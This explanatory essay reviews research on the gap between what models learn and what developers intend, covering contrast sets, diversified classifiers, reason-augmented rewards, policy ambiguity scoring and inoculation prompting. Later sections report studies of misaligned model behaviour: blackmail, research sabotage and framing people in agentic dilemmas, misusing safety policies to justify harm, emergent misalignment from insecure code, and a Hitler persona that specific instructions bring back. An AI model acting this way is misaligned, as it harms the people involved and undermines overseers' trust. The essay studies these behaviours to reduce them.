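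When training can produce either of two rules, an average over seeds can mislead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models with 80 seeds to turn statements into questions. The training sentences fit both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. With several mixtures of training data, most models scored close to either 0% or 100% on sentences that separated the two rules. An average of 50% would not describe any of those models, so the whole distribution needs reporting.

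### Whether seeds matter in larger models

Random variation seems to matter less in larger language models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models diverged partway through training, and the larger ones then grew more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on common words than on rare ones. Random variation may therefore still matter when measuring the gap, because the cases that separate two concepts are often rare.

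Classifiers fine-tuned from the same language model can classify the same text differently. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model 40 times to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published one. At least two of these versions disagreed on roughly 30% of texts. This measure counts a text even if only one version differs from the rest, in which case just 34 of the 595 possible pairs, or 6%, disagree. It also tends to rise with the number of versions, so it is best read alongside the average disagreement between pairs.

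Some of these conflicts were over texts on which human annotators had been unanimous, so the models were not simply reproducing their annotators' disagreements. The conflicts affected 38% of statements about race, compared with 20% of those aimed at women or men.

Reward models vary in a similar way. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a frozen language model and learned from the same comparisons. On each of four test sets, including one about safety, the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. That is a standard deviation of about two points, enough to turn a tie between two answers into a strong preference. The differences between the models also varied from answer to answer, so they could change how the models ranked the answers.

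### Training models to disagree

Retraining can fail to reveal a rival concept if every seed leads to the same easy shortcut. If a pedestrian detector always learns to detect crosswalks, 50 retrained copies will agree with each other and all be wrong about someone crossing elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) instead looks for rival solutions by training several models on the same labels while pushing them to rely on different features, then comparing their behavior on new cases.

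The method uses each model's input gradient, a list of numbers showing how much its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For two models with gradients v and w, the training loss includes a penalty of

cos²(v, w) = (v · w)² / ((v · v)(w · w)).

Suppose an image had only two features, stripes on the road and the outline of a person. A model that responds only to stripes has the gradient (1, 0), and one that responds only to outlines has (0, 1). The penalty for this pair is 0. Two stripe detectors get the maximum penalty of 1. A stripe detector and a model that uses both features equally, whose gradient is (1, 1), get 1²/(1 × 2) = 0.5.

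Real images have thousands of pixels, and models can avoid this penalty by each relying on different isolated pixels, which reveals nothing useful. The researchers therefore use unlabeled images to estimate how realistic images vary. They add a second penalty when a model's gradient points toward changes that don't occur in such images. Afterward, they can drop both penalties and train each model further on the parts of the images it relies on most.

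They tested this on collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four tiles matched the label, so a model could use any of them. Each of the four test sets kept one tile matched to the label and randomized the others. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each tile.

| Tile that still matched the label | Standard training | Eight rival models | Rival models after further training | Trained on that test's kind of data |
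|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 96.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | about 50% | 85.1% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 61.1% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | about 50% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Standard training found only the solution based on the handwritten digit, on a task where guessing would score 50%. The eight rival models found all four solutions. Even 1,024 models trained with the penalty for similar gradients, but without the one for unrealistic changes, did worse on average than these eight.

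The group also tried the method on classifying tissue images as tumor or normal. On images from new hospitals, a standard classifier scored 68.4%, while the best of 12 alternatives reached 81.6%, or 82.5% after further training and combining models. The classifiers' accuracy on images from the original hospitals did not indicate which would do well at the new ones.

These results assume that someone picks the right model for each test. The method can show that one detector responds to stripes and another to people, but not which of the two the label was meant to identify. That information has to come from outside the training set. For the tissue images, the group estimated that fewer than 1,000 labeled examples from the new hospitals would be enough to choose the right model.

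The method also needs unlabeled images resembling the expected new cases. In the collage test, these included the test images themselves. If a company's unlabeled footage never shows a wheelchair user, the method has little basis for treating wheelchairs as a realistic variation.

The method also isn't designed to find rival concepts that use the same feature in different ways. A model that calls men "tall" from 178 centimeters and one that starts at 180 both respond only to height. Their gradients point in the same direction, so the penalty treats them as the same solution, although they classify every man between the two cutoffs differently.

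### Small edits that should change the label

Developers who already suspect a shortcut can test for it directly with a contrast set, in which each case is paired with a version edited slightly so that the correct label changes. D'Amour's group calls tests on matched inputs contrastive evaluations and points out that average accuracy on a whole dataset can hide what these tests reveal.

| Concept | Original case | Edited case | Shortcut that would miss the change |
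|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | A woman is on a crosswalk: pedestrian | The same crosswalk without the woman: no pedestrian | Detecting crosswalks |
| Harmful | A user asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, to keep a child safe: harmless to answer | The user wants to put it in a relative's food: harmful to answer | Detecting talk of dangerous doses |
| Honest | A meeting is at four, but the model's calendar wrongly says three. It tells the user three: honest | The calendar says four, and the model still tells the user three: dishonest | Detecting false statements |

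In the last pair, the model makes the same false statement both times. Only what the model has reason to believe changes, so a detector of falsehood gives both versions the same label. The pair works only if the model read the calendar correctly, because otherwise the statement in the edited case might be a mistake rather than a lie.

Contrast sets are best scored by pair, with credit only when a model gets both versions right. A model that gives both versions the same answer gets half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs. Random guessing also gets half of the cases right, but it gets a quarter of the pairs. The pair score can therefore distinguish a model with a consistent shortcut from one that guesses, which accuracy on individual cases can't do.

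Developers can also make edits that should not change the label, such as giving the woman on the crosswalk a different coat. Otherwise, a model might do well just by changing its answer after any edit. Editing can introduce a new shortcut. If the software that removes the woman leaves a blurred patch, a detector could learn to recognize the blur.

A high score shows that the learned and intended concepts agree on the tested pairs, provided the people who labeled them knew what was intended. The concepts may still differ on cases between or beyond those pairs. Boundary cases are unsuitable for this test because both labels in a pair must be clear.

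### Scoring the ambiguity of a written policy

A developer can measure ambiguity in a guideline before anyone uses it to label data. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called DELTA, based on how much readers disagree about what a policy means for particular cases. The entropy of judges' verdicts on a rule measures something similar, but DELTA also separates each reader's own indecision from differences between readers.

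For each case, each rater says whether the policy permits it and, separately, whether the policy prohibits it. The case gets x = 1 if the rater answers yes only to "permits", x = 0 if the rater answers yes only to "prohibits", and x = 0.5 if the rater gives the same answer to both questions. Suppose a school's policy says that students can't use AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself. A rater may feel that the policy neither permits nor prohibits this, which gives x = 0.5.

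Let x̄ be the average over all raters, and treat each x as the chance that the rater would rule in favor of the case. Two rulings drawn at random from the pool then conflict with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄), which is at most one half. Doubling this gives a score between 0 and 1:

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).

The policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases. With ℓ raters, each d also splits exactly into two parts:

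d = (4/ℓ) Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²,

where s² is the variance of the raters' values. The sum measures each rater's own indecision, and 4s² measures differences between raters.

Suppose four people read a policy on harmful content and judge whether it permits the comic sketch about a religion's founder. Two say it does, one can't decide and one says it doesn't, so their values are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.

- The average is 2.5/4 = 0.625, so d = 4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.9375.
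- Only the undecided rater contributes to indecision, which is (4/4) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- The variance is 0.5625 − 0.625² = 0.171875, so the differences between raters contribute 4 × 0.171875 = 0.6875.

Most of the ambiguity therefore comes from readers who are sure of opposite answers. The total, d, would have been 1 if all four readers had been undecided, entirely from indecision, and also 1 if two had been sure of one answer and two of the other, entirely from differences between readers. An author who saw only d could not tell whether the policy fails to address the sketch or whether readers understand the policy in opposite ways.

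Recruiting raters for every draft is expensive, so Dong's group also built a version with simulated raters. A language model writes difficult cases, ideally ones that comply with one policy but violate another. It also invents pairs of people with opposing views, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A cheaper model then answers as each person.

To check the simulation, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on free speech and adapted 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. Simulated and real raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, so the simulation orders policies somewhat as people do but often misplaces them. With only 20 policies, the true correlation could be much weaker or stronger; if they were a random sample, a standard 95% interval would run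 from about 0.05 to 0.76.

The alternatives did worse. A language model's direct ratings of a policy's ambiguity correlated only weakly with the human scores, and scores based on a dictionary of word concreteness barely correlated at all. To expose the weakness of direct ratings, the researchers also built a set of policies whose wording hid how much people would disagree about them. The direct ratings put these in nearly the reverse of the correct order, while DELTA separated them correctly. The researchers acknowledge that someone could build a set to fool DELTA too.

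DELTA scores are comparable only between policies tested on the same cases with the same raters. A low score doesn't mean that a policy matches its author's intention, and neither does high agreement between annotators.

### Shared errors and unforeseen cases

Comparing models can reveal only the errors they don't all make. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a result that independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. If that always held, developers could estimate a model's error rate without labels.

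The figures from D'Amour and colleagues show that disagreement between models can greatly underestimate how often they are wrong. Their ResNet-50 copies were wrong on 24.1% of ordinary images, but pairs of them disagreed on only 16.0%. An average pair therefore agreed on 84.0% of the images, but both copies can have been right on at most 75.9%. On at least 8.1%, then, they gave the same answer, which didn't match the label. For the larger model, the same calculation gives at least 7.4%, more than half of its 13.8% error rate. Some of these labels may be wrong and the models right, but comparing the models can't show which.

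Agreement is also weak evidence that the instructions were clear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with important details missing and collected ten programs for each. For 50–73% of these tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model, all ten programs behaved identically. The models had settled on one reading, so their programs did not reveal that others were possible. DELTA's simulated raters could also agree when instructions are unclear, since a single model answers for all of them.

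Errors that annotators share with the model are even harder to detect. If both overlook wheelchair users in dark images, held-out accuracy, annotator agreement and retraining won't reveal the error. A contrast set wouldn't help if the same annotators labeled it.

Stress tests and contrast sets cover only the cases their makers can imagine, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that DELTA's generated cases may miss situations that no policy author would have anticipated. A random sample from real use doesn't depend on imagination, but it reliably finds only fairly common failures. If n random cases contain no failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 3,000 street images therefore suggests a failure rate below one in 1,000. But it probably contains no example of something that appears once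 in a million images, and it can't contain a vehicle that nobody has invented yet. Even when a failure appears in the sample, the person checking it has to recognize it as one.

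## How to narrow the gap

Retraining and contrast sets can show that a learned concept differs from the intended one, but developers then have to change what the model learns. Sometimes a small repair is enough, such as rewording an ambiguous rule or fitting a probe to cases where only one of two qualities is present, as Jayabahu did with allies and rivals. Researchers have also proposed more general methods, including choosing examples that separate rival concepts, supplying reasons along with the labels, and changing what the model learns from the same examples.

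### Two classifiers for cows and camels

Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can match all the labels by responding to the animal or to the ground. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis that learns both classifiers and then finds out which one people wanted. Besides the labeled images, it needs unlabeled ones that include some cows on sand and camels on grass. It has four steps:

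1. Build one network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share the earlier layers, but each gives its own answer.
2. Train every head to match the labels on the labeled images.
3. At the same time, penalize each pair of heads if one head's answers on the unlabeled images help to predict the other's.
4. Find the unlabeled images on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

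The penalty in step 3 is the mutual information between two heads,

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabeled images on which one head answers a and the other answers b. Suppose the four combinations of animal and ground are equally common. A head that responds to the animal and a head that responds to the ground then give each pair of answers a quarter of the time, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 and the penalty is 0. Two heads that both respond to the ground always agree, and their penalty is 1 bit, the maximum. A head that always gives the opposite answer to another also gets 1 bit. That is why the method doesn't simply reward disagreement, since a head and its exact opposite rely on the same feature.

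Lee's group tested DivDis on training sets in which an irrelevant feature matched the label every time. The table shows accuracy on the worst-scoring group of test cases, such as water birds pictured on land.

| Task | Feature that always matched the label | Guessing | Standard training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Water or land in the background | 50% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
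| Mouth slightly open or not | Lipstick | 50% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| How two sentences are logically related | Words such as "never" | 33% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

The standard model scored 7%, far below chance, because it had learned to classify the background. DivDis used 16 extra labels by default, but on the first task it did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128. Training the heads to differ was essential. When the researchers trained two models independently and used extra labels to pick the better one, the score was only 36.0%, presumably because both models had learned the background.

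Choosing between candidates takes few labels even without picking the images carefully. Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen labels are enough to identify the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. If that difference is 30 percentage points and the developer wants to be right 95% of the time, 98 labels are enough for two heads and 149 for twenty. It is therefore cheap to consider more candidates, but the candidates have to include the right one.

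A set of heads isn't guaranteed to include a good one. On the four-tile collages that Teney's group used, four heads reached 75.1% for the house number but only 53.4% for the vehicle, where guessing would give 50%. If the label had been meant to pick out vehicles, no number of extra labels would have helped, because there was no good head to choose.

The unlabeled images matter just as much. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that DivDis finds both the intended concept and the shortcut when the unlabeled data are balanced, but misses the intended concept when the correlation between the two is the reverse of that in the training data. This happens because DivDis penalizes mutual information between its heads' predictions. If the unlabeled images show only cows on sand and camels on grass, a head that classifies by animal and one that classifies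 by ground always give opposite answers. That pair gets the maximum penalty, so training moves away from the two concepts the developer needs to compare.

Balancing the unlabeled data may require already knowing the shortcut. In one medical test, many X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. Someone had to notice the drains before Lee's group could select unlabeled X-rays so that half showed one. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737.

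### Asking which concept was meant

A page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, describes a more general goal. A learner should notice when several fairly simple concepts fit its examples, and ask which one its teacher meant. The page calls this situation an inductive ambiguity. A person shown photographs of tanks in sunshine and empty forests under cloud might ask whether the label means tanks, sunny days or bright pictures. If words didn't help, they could draw a tank on a cloudy day and ask whether the label applies to it.

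This differs from the usual way of asking a teacher for labels, in which the learner assumes roughly what the concept is and asks about its boundary. Suppose a program has learned to label bright pictures as tanks and must find the cutoff. Ten well-chosen questions can narrow a range of brightness to about a thousandth of its width, because each answer halves it. But the program might show its teacher random pixels at different levels of brightness. The teacher, who doesn't know the purpose of these pictures, truthfully answers "not a tank" each time, and the program sets the cutoff very high.

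Every answer in that exchange is correct, but the program gets no closer to "tank" because the answers can only eliminate or adjust its candidate concepts, all of which concern brightness. DivDis has the same limitation when none of its heads has learned the right feature.

Arbital suggests ways to find missing candidates. One is to block the concept the program has learned and see whether it can learn a different one from the same labels, which is close to what DivDis and Teney's method do. Another is to generate random examples of the learned concept and test whether a second program can distinguish them from the real positive examples. If the learned concept is "bright", the random examples would look nothing like photographs of tanks, so the test would show that the photographs share something besides brightness. It wouldn't show whether that shared feature is part of the intended concept,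 because it could be the camera or a type of tree.

In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano argued that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what people would say about two proposed classifications of a new image. The difficulty would be getting the system to ask when people would want it to, rather than getting it to think of the alternatives. His argument is more plausible for today's language models than for a program that has seen only a few hundred photographs. A developer can ask a language model what else a set of labels might mean before training anything on them. Even so, the teacher may not have an answer yet. If asked about the baby in the pram, the car company would have to make a decision it hasn't made.

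### Reasons for a preference

Giving the reason for a preference can distinguish concepts that fit the same examples, without adding a new example. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, imagine someone training a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison is between the robot picking up a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red box. These preferences fit both "large" and "red". If the person adds "because the box is larger", the learner can identify size as the feature that mattered.

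Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction among the features the reward model uses. For simplicity, suppose the model describes each attempt by two numbers, one for size and one for redness, and adds them to get the reward. The large red box scores (3, 2), which adds up to 5, and the small blue box scores (1, 0), which adds up to 1. Half of the 4-point lead comes from size and half from color.

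A language model converts the reason into the direction (1, 0), which represents size. ReCouPLe then splits each reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. It trains the size part to predict the preference by itself, and penalizes the squared difference between the remainders, here (2 − 0)² = 4. The reward model can lower this penalty by giving no reward for redness. Under the original scores, a large blue box (3, 0) would tie with a small red one (1, 2). Once redness no longer counts, the large blue box wins 3 to 1.

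Real models use many more features, and the directions do not match them so neatly. Hwang's group tested the method in a simulator with cubes of two sizes. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the researchers swapped the colors for the test. The table shows how often image-based reward models gave the higher score to the attempt with the larger cube.

| Test after swapping colors | Comparisons only | Reasons as a separate score | ReCouPLe |
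|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, two tasks in training | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| Picking up, four tasks in training | 53.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |
| Pushing, two tasks in training | 67.3% | 81.3% | 98.7% |
| Pushing, four tasks in training | 86.7% | 96.7% | 100% |

In the third column, the model learned to score how well each attempt fitted the reason, but nothing stopped its main reward from relying on color too. ReCouPLe did better because it also penalized that reliance. In another version of the experiment, removing the penalty lowered average accuracy after the swap from 87.2% to 72.6%.

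The method doesn't need a reason for every comparison. In a version without images, accuracy on picking up the larger cube was 82.0% with all the reasons, 78.3% with a quarter of them, and 60.0% with none. Paraphrasing the reason in 16 ways raised accuracy to 86.7%.

Like adding reasons, going from two tasks to four improved the models, even those that learned from comparisons alone, perhaps because they saw more varied examples. The role of color also differed between tasks, so a model trained on all of them had some evidence against a fixed preference for red.

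The larger uncertainty is how ReCouPLe would handle reasons written by people, because a program generated every reason in these experiments, and every reason was true. People sometimes give a reason that sounds good instead of their real one. An annotator who preferred an answer for its confident tone might write "because it is more accurate". ReCouPLe would then push the reward toward accuracy, which could be an improvement. But the annotator could also name an irrelevant feature, and ReCouPLe would push the reward toward that instead.

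### Explaining good conduct

Language models can learn from much longer explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. A model working as a company's agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of trials.

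The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant did not misbehave. Misconduct fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training the model on the new responses, which discussed ethics and values more often.

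| Added training data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Correct conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct conduct with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where three million tokens of advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Training directly on similar dilemmas can lower the test score without improving behavior much elsewhere, for the same reason that a pedestrian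 detector can learn to detect crosswalks instead of pedestrians.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrations alone. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the extra instructions asked the model to be open, to follow rules and to leave important decisions to people. Those instructions probably changed what the assistant did as well as how it explained itself. In one sample response, the assistant plans to document the situation and object through proper channels, which counts as "did not take the bait" just as ignoring the bait would.

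The same doubt applies to the advice data. Claude wrote a first response under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, then reread the relevant part and rewrote the response. Training on the first drafts instead gave a misconduct rate of 19%, barely better than with no added training. Those drafts presumably gave reasons too, since they were advice on ethical questions. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, the judgment or the clarity of the writing. To find out whether the reasons matter, researchers would need pairs of responses that recommend the same conduct equally well and differ only in their reasons.

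In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a commitment to affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The examples were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese examples.

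The same study found that explaining an assistant's rules reduced misuse of them more than adding detailed rules did. With bare rules, one model misused its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules cut this to 12%, and adding explanations of about the same length cut it to 2%. For another model, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

### When the examples contradict the reasons

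*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such explanations influence what a model learns. Midtraining is training on documents after a model's general training and before its training as an assistant. The models trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships. The dispatchers followed a charter of rules in one set of documents and maximized profit in the other. Each model then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

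When the motives later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. This fell to 13% after the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, so that the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The reverse change cut the other model's choice of profit from 92% to 46%.

As in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of the levels made a large difference, a few examples that separated the rival concepts had a strong effect. Here they outweighed a vast number of documents, which suggests that giving reasons helps mainly when the examples fit more than one concept. Good reasons may not make up for a small number of wrong labels, and real training sets often contain more than 2% wrong labels.

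Both versions of the charter model could state the rules and expressed about equal support for them in conversation, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. The documents also did not reliably teach rules that the examples never demonstrated. A further set of examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. One model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. For a different model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

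Researchers disagree about whether such effects survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov's group found that they did. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the charter documents raised rule-following by 34 percentage points when the model then learned from examples, but by only 8 points when it learned from rewards without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after training in reasoning, and did not appear in more realistic tests of chat and agents. What each experiment rewarded may explain part of the difference. Kutasov's group rewarded harmless behavior, which agreed with the documents, while the dispatcher could earn its rewards just as well by pursuing profit.

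### Removing a concept during training

Developers who suspect an unwanted concept can try to keep the model from using it. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, they first find a direction in the model's activations that represents the concept. They then remove it each time the model processes a training example. If h is the list of activations and u is a direction of length 1, the model continues with

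h′ = h − (h · u)u.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (0, 1), then h′ = (3, 0). The model can't use the unwanted direction during training, so training has to lower the loss in some other way.

This method requires identifying the right direction, which may be hard, as the work on truth probes showed. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds the direction without labels for the concept, using the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's parameters. It also tries to remove only the false correlation and leave the concept available. The pedestrian detector, for example, would lose some useful evidence if it couldn't represent crosswalks at all, because people really are more common on them.

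Concept ablation has had mixed results so far. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared several methods on nine tasks, each with one trait the model should learn and one it should not. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two than the best alternatives. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used concept ablation to try to remove the traces that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves in a model's activations. Removing five directions in a middle layer reduced the traces modestly, but substantial ones remained in every model.

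### Asking for the unwanted trait

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. This doesn't require access to the model's activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

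The proposed explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Training penalizes a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct output. Suppose a model would start an answer in Spanish with probability 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The instruction then reduces the penalty from 6.9 to 0.1, so training does little to make the model more inclined to speak Spanish in general. The model still gives capital letters a low probability, so it learns to use them.

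Several results fit this explanation. An instruction that resembled a successful one but did not describe the trait had no such effect. The researchers also taught a smaller model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar test with a character who used capital letters worked less well.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment from narrow training data such as insecure code. Tan's group added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three kinds of training data, and each time the model gave far fewer misaligned answers but still learned the narrow behavior. Riché and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation reduced misalignment by 75–90% during reinforcement learning in Anthropic's production training environments.

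An inoculation can also weaken traits that developers want. In the experiment with GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish made the model use capitals less. Inoculation also works poorly when an instruction can't produce the unwanted trait, for example because the model refuses to write hate speech or doesn't know a secret code. Riché's group therefore trained a small removable set of parameters to produce the trait, attached it during the main training and then discarded it. This worked on all three tasks they designed to defeat inoculation prompts, but the results across all nine tasks varied too much to show how large the overall advantage is.

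### What brings the trait back

An inoculated model may have learned to show the unwanted trait only under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When an ordinary fine-tuned model was asked for its name in that format, 31% of its answers identified it as Hitler. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they tested these models without an instruction, the persona almost disappeared in nine of them.

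These models said they were Hitler nearly every time when the inoculation instruction was restored. Other instructions also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced it in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often produced it.

The examples again underdetermined the intended concept. Every training example had the same instruction, so the examples fit "show the trait when asked to", which developers intended, but also "show it when the instruction mentions roleplay" and "show it when there is an instruction like this one". A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar instructions brought it back, so the effect of the wording is hard to predict.

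The control experiment, in which the insecure code was meant for teaching, had the same hidden problem. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples again seemed well behaved on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the researchers framed the questions as preparation for a class. GPT-4o, trained the same way, did so 0.3% of the time.

Training a model on its own responses helps narrow the gap. Dubiński's group trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction. When they later repeated the exact instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*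 (2026) used an invented word in the instruction instead of an ordinary description. Misalignment still increased when that word appeared in a later prompt, and often did even when the prompt negated the instruction.

The obvious remedy is to add examples that separate the possible conditions. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) did this with training sets in which only 5% of the examples showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They paired these clean examples with varied instructions that did not ask for the unwanted trait, including some that forbade it. They repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training. The other examples kept the inoculation instruction.

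In all six of their tasks, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated instructions than it did after ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples without changing their instructions helped less, so both the contrast between instructions and the number of clean examples mattered.

Sorting the examples does not have to be perfect. Treating a clean example as mixed did little harm, but putting mixed examples in the clean group substantially increased the unwanted trait. A developer should therefore put an example in the clean group only if it is almost certainly clean, even if that leaves few in the group. People can still bring out the trait by asking for it directly.

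### What each approach takes for granted

These methods help in different situations because they require developers to know different things.

| Approach | What developers need | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separating examples | Cases on which the rival concepts differ, and someone who can label them | The intended concept is not a candidate, or nobody can judge the cases |
| Reasons | True reasons, and a model that connects them to the right features | The examples contradict the reasons, or the model repeats the reasons without acting on them |
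| Concept ablation and inoculation | A way to identify the unwanted trait, as a direction or an instruction | Nobody suspects the trait, or removing it also removes something useful |

Once engineers know that a pedestrian detector relies on crosswalks, separating examples are the natural choice, because they are easy to photograph and anyone can label them. Written reasons would be harder to use, because a detector trained only on images can't understand words. If nobody knows about the shortcut, DivDis may still find it, as long as the unlabeled footage includes people away from crosswalks.

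Reasons are better suited to teaching "harmful". A language model can already distinguish a parent's worry about a painkiller from a plan to poison a relative, so an explanation that refers to the person's purpose covers many requests that aren't in the examples. Developers still need some examples in which the purpose and the wording suggest different labels, since a few contrary labels can undo the explanation's effect. Reasons also can't resolve a dispute like the one over the comic sketch, because each side has reasons for its view.

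"Honest" is the hardest of the three. If every honest answer in a training set is also the answer people expect, developers can easily name the unwanted concept, "what people expect to hear". But an instruction to give the expected answer would explain every label in the set, leaving the model little to learn about honesty. In the Spanish experiment, by contrast, the instruction explained the language but not the capital letters, so the model could still learn to use them. Inoculation therefore works better when an unwanted trait accompanies a wanted one than when the two are rival explanations of the same label.

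Developers can teach the difference between answering honestly and saying what people expect by using questions with surprising answers that they have checked, and by explaining why those answers are right. They can't label the cases that worried Christiano and colleagues, in which the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there and nobody can tell. What the model learned from questions people can check would have to carry over to these cases.
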